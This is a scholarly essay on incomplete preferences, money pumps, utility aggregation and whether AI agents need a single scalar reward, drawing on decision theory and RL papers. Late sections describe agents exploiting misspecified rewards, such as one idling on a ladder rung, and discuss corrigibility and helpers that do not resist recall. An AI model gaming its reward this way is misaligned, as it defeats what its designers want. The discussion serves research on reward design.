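Suppose a mother puts her daughter's safety strictly before everything else. Her first choice is to have an ice cream while her daughter is safe, her second is to go without the ice cream while her daughter is safe, and the worst outcome is for her daughter to be hurt. She won't accept any risk to her daughter for an ice cream, which breaks continuity. No utility function fits these preferences. If the outcomes had utilities of 101, 100 and 0, for example, a gamble with a 0.995 chance of the best and a 0.005 chance of the worst would have an expected utility of about 100.5. That is more than the 100 she would get by declining, so she would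 take the gamble. Other numbers would change only how small the risk had to be for her to accept it.

Two numbers can represent her preferences: the probability that her daughter is safe and a measure of her own expected enjoyment. She compares options by safety, and considers enjoyment only when they are equally safe. This ordering is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words by their first letter, then by their second. Her preferences can satisfy the three axioms other than continuity, so she is consistent even though no single number measures what she wants. Gustafsson thinks he has compelling arguments for those three axioms, but only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

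Few people have priorities this strict. Parents drive their children to the beach despite the small risk. Someone who refused all such risks would hardly ever use the second number, because almost any two options differ slightly in safety. Rejecting continuity is therefore of little use to most people with several goals. Their more common difficulty is that they can't rank some pairs of options at all.

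### Two careers and a small improvement

Suppose a woman has job offers as a vet and as a translator, and after thinking hard about both she prefers neither. The vet's practice then offers her another £100 a year. She prefers the improved offer to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the translator's job. She was therefore not indifferent between the two original offers, because if she had been, even a small improvement should have made her prefer the vet's job.

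Let V be the original offer from the practice, V+ the improved one and T the translator's job. Thornley says that someone in her position has a *preferential gap* between V and T. Her preferences are incomplete because neither V ≽ T nor T ≽ V holds. She still has to choose, but picking one job doesn't show that she ranks them equally or that she prefers the one she picks.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, discuss completeness because representing a goal by a single reward signal requires it. They quote the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, since it has to be greater in some respect, such as length. The woman can likewise compare her jobs by salary or travel, but these comparisons may not give her an overall ranking. They also note that the game theorist Robert Aumann criticised completeness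 in 1962 for demanding so much of the person who has the preferences.

Gustafsson answers the worry that completeness is too demanding by taking a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one were to compare them. A pocket calculator can work out any sum someone enters without storing all the answers, and a finite mind could likewise have complete preferences without storing every ranking. But this doesn't help with the woman, who has already made the comparison and reached no ranking.

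She may still be able to choose well without a ranking. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show that the small-improvement argument is one of three related arguments, and work out when these arguments reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that none of the three need reveal a problem for rational choice.

### Several utility functions for one person

Aumann showed that an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a weaker kind of utility function. Whenever she prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher number, but a higher number doesn't always mean she prefers it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later gave a fuller representation that uses a set of utility functions. She likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility. In *The shape of incomplete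 preferences*, Nau proves a related result for an agent whose probabilities may also be imprecise.

Two functions are enough for the woman with the job offers:

| | V | V+ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving more weight to animals | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Giving more weight to languages | 3 | 4 | 6 |

V+ ranks above V in both rows, so she prefers V+ to V. The order of V+ and T differs between the rows, so she has no preference between those two.

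Each row takes account of animals, languages and money but weighs them differently, so the rows are not her separate ends. A person can have several ends and only one utility function, like the retired man, or one end and several functions, as a hedonist might if she couldn't compare a short, intense pleasure with a long, mild one. Whether an agent's preferences are complete is therefore a different question from how many final ends she has.

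Incomplete preferences can still give definite guidance about gambles. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes will contain the vet's contract and which the translator's, then adds £100 a year to whichever contract is on the left. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the woman should prefer the left envelope, because it gives her equal chances of an improved V and an improved T, while the right gives her equal chances of the ordinary versions. She should prefer it even though the envelopes must hold either V+ on the left and T on the right, or an improved T on the left and V on the right, and she has no preference in either case. The two utility functions also favour the left envelope. If the extra money also adds one point to T, each row gives the left envelope an expected utility of 5.5 and the right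 one 4.5.

### Losing money through a series of trades

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards, even though she knew in advance what offers she would get. Gustafsson introduces the idea with the example of a professor in 1955. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean charges him $20 each time he swaps his contract for one he prefers. After three swaps, he has the contract he started with and $60 less.

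The professor's preferences run in a circle, but the woman's don't. A different money pump, which Thornley traces to Chang, might still catch her:

1. She holds V+, and someone offers to exchange it for T. She prefers neither, so she may accept.
2. The same person then offers to exchange T for V. Again she prefers neither, so she may accept.
3. She now has V, although she could have kept V+, which she prefers.

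Thornley points out that her preferences don't force her to make either exchange. She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up V+ for T, she refuses to exchange T for V and becomes a translator.

He also argues that this policy will never make her act against her preferences. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows what offers are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she had turned down X, and the policy now ruled out Y because she prefers X to Y, leaving only Z. If she preferred Y to Z, the policy would make her take the option she likes less. But then she would also prefer X to Z, so both available options would be worse than X. She would have foreseen this and kept X.

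Gustafsson rejects the policy because it depends on the past. According to his principle of *Decision-Tree Separability*, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. When the woman chooses between T and V, she can no longer have V+, so the fact that she once could should not affect her choice. In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson says that his argument has two parts, the money pump and the defence of Separability, and that the defence is the part that rules out Thornley's policy.

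If she has no reason to refuse V at the second step, she might seem safest refusing the exchange at the first. Moving to T can't lead to anything she prefers to V+, and it might lead to V, which is worse. But Gustafsson constructs another money pump that exploits this caution. Let V− be a vet's contract slightly worse than V, and T− a translator's contract slightly worse than T. The changes are small enough that she still has no preference between any vet's contract and any translator's contract. She holds V+ and gets up to four offers:

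1. She can exchange V+ for V, which ends the offers.
2. If she refuses, she can take V− instead.
3. If she refuses that, she can take T.
4. If she refuses that, she chooses between V+ and T−.

We can work out what a cautious agent would do by starting at the end. At step 4 she might choose either contract. At step 3 she therefore takes T, because going on risks T− and can't get her anything she prefers to T. At step 2 she might take V− or go on, expecting to take T next. At step 1 she accepts V, because going on risks V− and, given what she expects to choose later, can't get her anything she prefers to V. So she gives up £100 a year, although she could have kept V+ by refusing every exchange.

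Her loss comes from guarding against choices she doesn't have to make. If she follows Thornley's policy and knows that she will, she can go on to step 4, where she won't take T− because she has already turned down T. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain how she will break ties, and says that her certainty makes no difference unless it would be irrational to break her own rule, a possibility that Separability excludes. But a choice can be permissible even if she knows she won't make it. When she prefers neither option, she has to pick somehow, and picking based on what she has turned down seems harmless. Gustafsson has shown that completeness follows from some plausible principles about rational planning, but someone with a preferential gap can reasonably give up one of those principles rather than accept completeness.

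### The committee inside the agent

AI safety researchers took up the same question because they wanted to know whether a capable artificial agent would have to act on one utility function. John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that it wouldn't. He compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms. Both will agree to add either topping to a plain pizza, but they won't agree to exchange one topping for the other, so the committee keeps whichever it has. The committee never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, yet no single utility function describes its preferences. Such a committee can represent any consistent preferences among finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the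 preferences, which is two in this example.

Wentworth later changed his mind. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents the main disagreement as whether a competent agent only has to avoid giving something up for nothing, or also has to take every guaranteed gain. The committee meets the first requirement but can fail the second.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell show how two people who can each veto a trade may miss an outcome they both prefer. John prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They have a mushroom pizza and would both rather have pepperoni, but they can get it only by first trading for anchovy. John vetoes that trade, and David would veto the next one, from anchovy to pepperoni.

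They can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes at random. Suppose that, over 100 evenings, they would otherwise have had mushroom 40 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 30 times. John gives up his veto just often enough to turn ten mushroom evenings into anchovy ones, and David gives up his just often enough to turn ten anchovy evenings into pepperoni ones. They now have mushroom 30 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 40 times, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this sort has a reason to commit to a complete ranking, and so to a utility function. They present this as an intuitive argument rather than a full proof, and note that it assumes John and David expect the same offers.

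In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the committee does badly because of its veto rule, not because its preferences are incomplete. If John and David know the pepperoni offer is coming, they can accept anchovy to reach it. Wentworth answered that agents often don't know which offers are coming. Thornley then extended his rule to cover uncertainty by treating anchovy as a gamble with some chance of pepperoni. If John and David prefer the gamble to mushroom, they take it, and if they have no preference, neither choice is a mistake.

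Sami Petersen supported Thornley in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) by proposing a rule for choosing between whole plans. An agent following it sets aside any plan that is worse than another available plan, then picks any remaining plan that isn't worse than one she could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty and with incomplete preferences.

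Critics worried that an agent who followed such a rule would gradually start to behave as if her preferences were complete. Petersen, writing with Eric Chen, compares her to a mule that can't rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict that it will eat the hay, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay when it set off. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule just makes the agent complete all her preferences at the first step. That may matter to someone who needs to predict what she will do, but it doesn't show that she ranked the plan she picked above the others.

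In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth made the better point that the agents in Thornley's examples never actively want to keep their preferences incomplete. Thornley accepts that this is a problem for his proposal, because an agent with a gap in its preferences may not object to filling it. The woman with two job offers might be content to wake up tomorrow preferring to be a vet. Even so, an agent with no reason to keep a gap may also have no reason to fill it.

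Suppose Wentworth and Lorell are right and the committee signs its agreement. One utility function now describes what the committee chooses, but John still prefers pepperoni to anchovy, and David still prefers anchovy to pepperoni. If John and David stand for two ends of one person, that person has found a consistent way to pursue both ends without replacing them with a third.

### Must the function be a weighted sum?

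The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. A reader commenting on *Why Not Subagents?* applied the theorem to members of a committee like John and David. We can also apply it to one person's ends, if we treat each end as a member with its own ranking of lotteries. The assumptions are then:

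- The ranking of lotteries by each end, considered alone, satisfies the four axioms.
- The person's overall ranking also satisfies them.
- If two lotteries are equally good as far as each end is concerned, she is indifferent between them overall. This condition is called *Pareto indifference*.

The retired man shows how these lead to a sum. Suppose the coming year may or may not go well with his granddaughter, and may or may not go well with his telescope. He can choose between two gambles on the toss of a coin. In one, either both go well or neither does. In the other, exactly one goes well, and the coin decides which. Each end has a fifty per cent chance of going well in either gamble, so by Pareto indifference he must be indifferent between them. If W is his overall utility function, then

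½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(granddaughter only) + ½W(telescope only)

If we set W(neither) to 0, then W(both) = W(granddaughter only) + W(telescope only). A good year at the telescope adds the same amount to his life whether or not things go well with his granddaughter. His original formula, 2√g + √t, was already a sum of this kind, with weights of 2 and 1.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The reader who applied it noted that the weights could amount to doing whatever John wants and ignoring David. To rule out a weight of zero, we must also assume that the agent prefers an option whenever it is better for one end and no worse for any other. Even then, the weights only describe how much each end already matters to her, so she can't use the theorem to find out how much each *should* matter.

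A pluralist can also reject the assumptions. The woman with two job offers rejects completeness for her overall ranking, so no single set of weights describes her. The mother who puts her daughter's safety first rejects continuity. A pluralist might also doubt that an end has a ranking of its own. Harsanyi's members were people with preferences, but an end such as astronomy has none, so the man himself has to judge whether, for astronomy alone, a certain but middling year is better than a gamble on a splendid one. His answer may depend on how the rest of his life is going.

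Pareto indifference is the most interesting assumption to reject. The man might prefer the gamble in which exactly one thing goes well, because he dreads a year with neither his granddaughter's company nor the stars. His preference is consistent, since he cares about how his two ends combine as well as about each of them, and a weighted sum of the two leaves that out. Anyone who wants an aggregate end as a structured whole, rather than as a list, has preferences like his. A defender of the sum can add a third term for the balance between the two ends, but this restores the weighted sum only by treating the arrangement of the man's life as another thing he wants.

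## The reward signal: giving a learning agent one number or several

Engineers who train a learning program usually have to put everything they want from it into one number. In *reinforcement learning*, a program, or *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the *reward*. A program learning to drive a taxi might gain a point for each passenger it delivers and lose a thousand for a collision. The agent's *policy* is how it picks actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Engineers often *discount* later rewards, for example by taking ten per cent off a reward for each step it takes to arrive.

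The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that one number of this kind is enough for any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as saying that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, as opposed to a list of numbers, or *vector*.

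Bowling and colleagues consider both agents that work out the reward from their own observations and agents that receive it from a designer with her own goals. Like a utility function, a single reward can represent several final ends, so the designer may have more than one final end even if Sutton is right.

### A fifth axiom, about time

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for each step as the utility it adds. But this reward may depend on the whole history so far, and an agent would need a complete memory to compute it. Engineers generally want a *Markov* reward, which depends only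 on the latest observation and action.

For that, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The extra step may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which is the same for every pair of histories:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Without discounting, γ(t) is always 1. The axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either "t, then A" or B, and the other gives either A or "t, then B". The step t has an even chance of happening in both, so the agent must not care whether t delays history A or history B.

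The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r, with a discount factor γ, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The value of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

The fifth axiom rules out goals for which an earlier step can reverse which of two later steps is better. A robot that should water a fern exactly once a day has such a goal. Watering the fern in the evening is better than leaving it alone, unless the robot already watered it that morning, in which case it is worse. An engineer can fix this by giving the robot a moisture sensor and rewarding it for watering dry soil. The original reward failed because it depended on too little information, and splitting it into several numbers would not have helped.

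### Limits and risks

Other goals break the older axioms. A taxi company might want to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Bowling and colleagues show that such a *constrained* goal can violate independence, and a simple case with invented numbers shows how:

| Option | Earnings per trip | Energy per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | £10 | 8 units |
| Back road | £6 | 4 units |
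| Staying parked | £0 | 0 units |

If the budget is an average of 5 units, the company prefers the back road to the motorway, which uses too much energy. If each route is instead mixed with an even chance of staying parked, the motorway mixture earns £5 and uses 4 units on average, while the back-road mixture earns £3 and uses 2. Both are within the budget, so the company prefers the motorway mixture. This reversal violates independence, because both routes were mixed with the same third option.

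The best policy is to take the motorway on one trip in four and the back road on the others, which earns an average of £7 and uses exactly 5 units. A single reward can't pick out this policy. If the reward subtracts £1 for each unit of energy, both routes score 2, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that exceed the budget. At any other price, one route scores higher, so the taxi does best by taking it every time.

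A defender of the reward hypothesis might say that the company has described its goal badly. If it would pay for a sixth unit of energy when the fare was high enough, it has a trade-off rather than a limit, and one number can express that. Many supposed limits are probably trade-offs of this kind. But if the limit comes from a contract with the electricity supplier, the company may be unwilling to exceed it at any price.

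Goals that involve risk cause a different problem. In another of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 itself. Its designer wants a high total but dislikes variation, so she scores each policy by its average total minus, say, three times its variance. If the agent always takes 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the policy scores 0.75. If it always takes the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, with no variance, so the policy scores 1. The second policy is better, but the agent has to remember what it received first to follow it. A Markov reward never requires such memory, because some policy without memory always does at least as well as any policy with it.

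Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom and say the designer can fix it by making the reward depend on the first payment too. That works for this choice, but Abel and colleagues point out that the independence axiom also excludes risk-sensitive goals.

### Two villages and one van

The example of a van that delivers hot lunches to two villages shows what a single number leaves out. The van can spend the day in either village and deliver ten lunches there. If it serves both, it loses time on the road and delivers only four to each. The three policies, north only, south only and both, return (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

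An engineer who wants one reward might give a northern lunch a weight of w and a southern one 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. The policies then score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two scores at least 5, so the third policy never scores highest. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the line that joins the other two points. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours a compromise that lies below such a line.

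The van could also toss a coin each morning and spend the day in whichever village wins. Each village would then receive five lunches a day on average, which is more than the four it gets when the van serves both. But on any given day, one village would get no lunch at all. The best policy depends on what counts as success:

| Measure of success | North only | South only | Coin toss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
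| Average number of lunches a day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Average for the village that does worse over time | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Average of each day's smaller count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A caterer paid by the lunch would use the first measure, a weighted sum. If the van delivered library books, which can wait a day, the second measure might be fair to both villages, and the coin toss would be best. The third measure suits lunches, because people need to eat every day.

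A single reward can express the third measure, even though that measure isn't a weighted sum of the two counts. If the reward can depend on the day's deliveries, the engineer can give the van a reward equal to the smaller count at the end of each day. This reward expresses an aggregate end with some structure, namely a day on which both villages eat, and the van gets the most reward by serving both.

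No single reward can express the second measure. The expected reward for a coin toss between two policies is the average of their expected rewards, so if north only and south only score the same, the coin toss must too. But the second measure ranks the coin toss above both.

### Which goals reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general result about cases like the second measure. They consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule that ranks its policies by the expected total of each reward. Their theorem is that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

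R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

Here, s is the situation and a is the action. So if no weighted sum gives the right ranking, no other single Markov reward will. Skalse and Abate compare this to Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums. They couldn't apply his theorem directly, because an agent may have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can bring about only some of the lotteries between them.

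The second measure in the table ranks policies by their lowest expected total. According to one corollary, a single Markov reward can't express this rule unless one of the original rewards has the lowest total under every policy, in which case the others never matter. Similar corollaries hold for strict priorities, for counting how many goals reach a minimum level, and for maximising one reward once another is high enough. The theorem doesn't cover the third measure, because that measure depends on what happens each day and not only on expected totals.

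The theorem is about ranking *all* policies, including bad ones. A single reward can do much more if an engineer cares only about which policy comes top. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some Markov reward makes that policy the best. An engineer could reward the van for every correct turn on the route through both villages, but she would have to know the route already, and training is supposed to find it. Skalse and Abate also point out that training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. This seems a good reason to prefer their stricter standard.

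They also describe goals about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. A Markov reward typically can't express these either, even when the goal has only one part.

### Keeping the rewards apart

Vamplew and colleagues were replying to *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward could account for all the abilities that make up intelligence. They considered a scalar reward the general case, and methods for several objectives solutions to special problems. Vamplew and colleagues replied that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so an agent that can handle several rewards can also handle one.

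Their most practical argument is that keeping separate scores makes it easier to adapt when priorities change. Suppose the van has recorded northern and southern lunches separately, and the council decides that southern lunches now matter twice as much. The van can apply the new weights to what it has already learned about each village. If it had recorded only a combined score, it couldn't tell how much of that score came from the south and would have to learn again.

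They also argue from biology. Evolution selects for successful reproduction, but it has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they infer that one signal could not combine the two. That doesn't follow, because the formula for a single signal can weight pain more heavily now and hunger more heavily by the evening, though the different timescales make it harder to write.

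According to Bowling and colleagues, Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that vector rewards can express strictly more goals than scalar ones. They add that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms. Vector rewards will therefore seem of little use to someone who thinks rational preferences must satisfy the axioms, but quite useful to someone who accepts strict limits or incomparable goods.

An agent that receives a vector of rewards also needs a rule for choosing between options. A van with two separate counts can still take only one route, so it has to choose between (4, 4) and the coin toss.

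### Dogma and evolution

Abel and colleagues call the reward hypothesis one of three "dogmas" of reinforcement learning, though they admit the word hardly fits. Sutton offered the hypothesis as a way to organise people's thinking, and it led to many of the field's best-known results. Abel and colleagues still accept the use of rewards, but they ask engineers to remember that writing down a Markov reward commits them to all five axioms, and to be open to other ways of describing goals.

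In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) distinguish an organism's terminal goal, which is to survive long enough to reproduce, from the instrumental goals that serve it, such as keeping its temperature steady. They argue that the terminal goal violates completeness because evolution produces organisms whose ways of living are too different to rank, such as grass and grasshoppers.

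But completeness is a condition on one agent's preferences. Even if nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, a grasshopper might have a complete ranking of the actions available to it.

Their argument about instrumental goals is better. They accept that having many drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number. But they object that many drives work as limits, since an animal that gets too hot or too dry will die. An animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a set level has a constrained goal, like the taxi company's, and can violate independence in the same way. As with the company, this holds only if the limit is strict, so that no meal, however large, would tempt the animal to exceed it.

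### Four drives in one body

Experiments have also compared agents that learn from one combined reward with agents that learn from several. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an animal on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. The animal had an internal level for each resource, representing things like water and sugar. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step, and the animal had to bring it up to 5 and keep it there. It could see its own levels and the nine squares around it, and it had 30,000 steps in which to learn.

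One version of the animal used a single neural network, with a reward that combined all four levels. The other used four smaller networks, each with a reward for only one level. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. In the second version, each network estimated how good every possible move would be for its own drive. The animal added up the four estimates for each move and, apart from occasional random steps, made the move with the highest total.

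Learning agents usually start with a period of mostly random movement to find out what is around them. The single network did better with a longer random period, up to 10,000 steps, the longest that Dulberg and colleagues tried. The four networks needed almost no random movement to do at least as well as the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that following one drive also gives the agent experience that is useful for the others. When thirst takes the agent to the water, for example, the network for sugar learns about a place it would never have led the agent to.

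Halfway through another test, they fixed one of the levels at 20, a value new to both versions. The single network became much worse at controlling the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the four networks performed almost as they had before.

This second result may owe more to the reward formula than to the number of networks. The single network's reward was the fall in

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

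where each d is the distance of one level from its target. If the other levels are on target, bringing one level from a distance of 1 to a distance of 0 earns 1 point. When the fourth level is stuck at a distance of 15, the same improvement earns only about 0.002. If the stuck level stayed in the formula, as the published equation implies, the single network had almost no incentive left to look after the other three. Each of the four networks had its own formula, so its incentive did not change. A combined reward that simply added the squares of the distances would have made a fairer comparison.

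The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments and larger numbers of needs. The separate learners again explored without outside help and adapted better when the environment changed, and they coped well as the number of needs grew. The group suggests this may be one reason people have long described themselves as having several selves.

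In the 2022 design, however, the animal still settles conflicts by adding four numbers. Someone with a single end could have good reason to build such an animal, just as a company with one aim may have several departments. The experiments therefore support keeping goals separate while an agent learns, but they give little reason to think its final objective must have several parts.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

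A designer who wants an agent to serve several of her goals must also decide which of them belong in the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health. Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices don't distinguish the two cases, so they tend to reward things people value only as means.

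Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can turn out in an example with three situations: waiting, taking a step towards the goal, and reaching the goal. Waiting gives a reward of 0, the step gives −1, and reaching the goal gives a large reward, after which the agent has to wait again. Suppose the large reward is 20 and the wait lasts 100 turns on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 turns and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 a turn.

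Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the agent 1 point for the step, because the step usually leads to something good. The agent can earn 1 point every turn by staying at that step, but only 21 points in 102 turns by completing the cycle, so it never leaves. By the designer's real standard, it loses 1 point a turn, which is the worst possible result.

They prove that in this example, even a slight tendency to reward the agent for being *about* to achieve something has this effect, as long as the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only their three-situation example, but they describe similar behaviour in an agent that other researchers had trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

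MacDonald's distinctions between kinds of subordination help to explain what a designer should include in the reward. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a walking holiday with her brother. The train tickets are merely instrumental, so the assistant should drop them if a friend offers a lift, since she loses nothing by going by car. Her brother's company is a constituent of the holiday she wants, and an assistant that treated it as an instrument might replace him with a faster walker. She could decide to spend a day at a museum without him, but she would be giving up part of what she wanted. The reward should therefore include his company and leave out the tickets.

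When an end is subordinate as a means, the reward can count the same benefit twice. If she enjoys cooking in the evenings and it also saves money, the reward should count her enjoyment and the savings once each. An extra bonus for cooking because it is cheap would count the savings again. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* gives a similar warning about adding up instrumental values.

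When one end is a more specific version of another, the designer should reward the vaguer one if possible. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a particular village because she wants somewhere quiet, but the village is hosting a motorcycle rally. The assistant should look for another quiet place, which it can do only if it knows that she wanted quiet.

Engineers still have a practical reason to reward means. An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to learn, and small rewards for progress speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell for adding such rewards without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gains points for moving closer to the goal and loses them when it moves away, so it gains nothing by standing still or going in circles. To use the method, the designer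 must know which rewards are for progress and which are for the goal itself.

### Could an agent do without final goals?

Wentworth and Lorell, who had earlier argued that agents have a reason to fill gaps in their preferences, think instrumental goals could make artificial agents safer. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), they imagine someone who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if he has to go out for cocoa powder first, he takes care not to melt the oven or break the eggs, because he still needs them. His instrumental goal of getting cocoa powder therefore has unstated limits that his final goal lacks.

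In a restaurant, these limits extend to other people. A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the restaurant's success leaves the counter clear and puts the eggs where the other chefs will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell liken this to *corrigibility*, an AI agent's willingness to let people understand and correct what it does. They suggest building an agent with no final goals. It would treat every goal as if it were instrumental and avoid getting in the way of things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as clean plates and money.

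Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a direction for research, and they haven't tested it or worked out the theory. One difficulty is that the baker is careful with the eggs only because he wants the cake, so if he has no final goal, it is unclear why he should care whether the eggs are intact. They could answer that the designer would train the agent to protect generally useful things directly. But then protecting those things looks like a final goal, and the agent on the ladder shows what can happen when an agent pursues a means without regard to what it is for.

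The contrast also depends on giving the baker only one final goal. If he also loved his wife for her own sake, he wouldn't let the oven burn the house down with her in it, even after the cake was done. Several final goals can limit one another much as the instrumental goals in the restaurant do.

A related proposal treats the difference between instrumental and terminal goals as a matter of degree, with a goal being more instrumental the more closely some larger process manages it. For example, an agent that sends a helper for coffee should be able to call the helper back when it decides on tea, and the helper shouldn't resist. This describes errands well, but how closely a goal is managed doesn't determine whether it is instrumental. A violinist whose strict employer manages her every hour can still love music for its own sake, and an instrumental errand can continue unsupervised long after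 everyone has forgotten its purpose.
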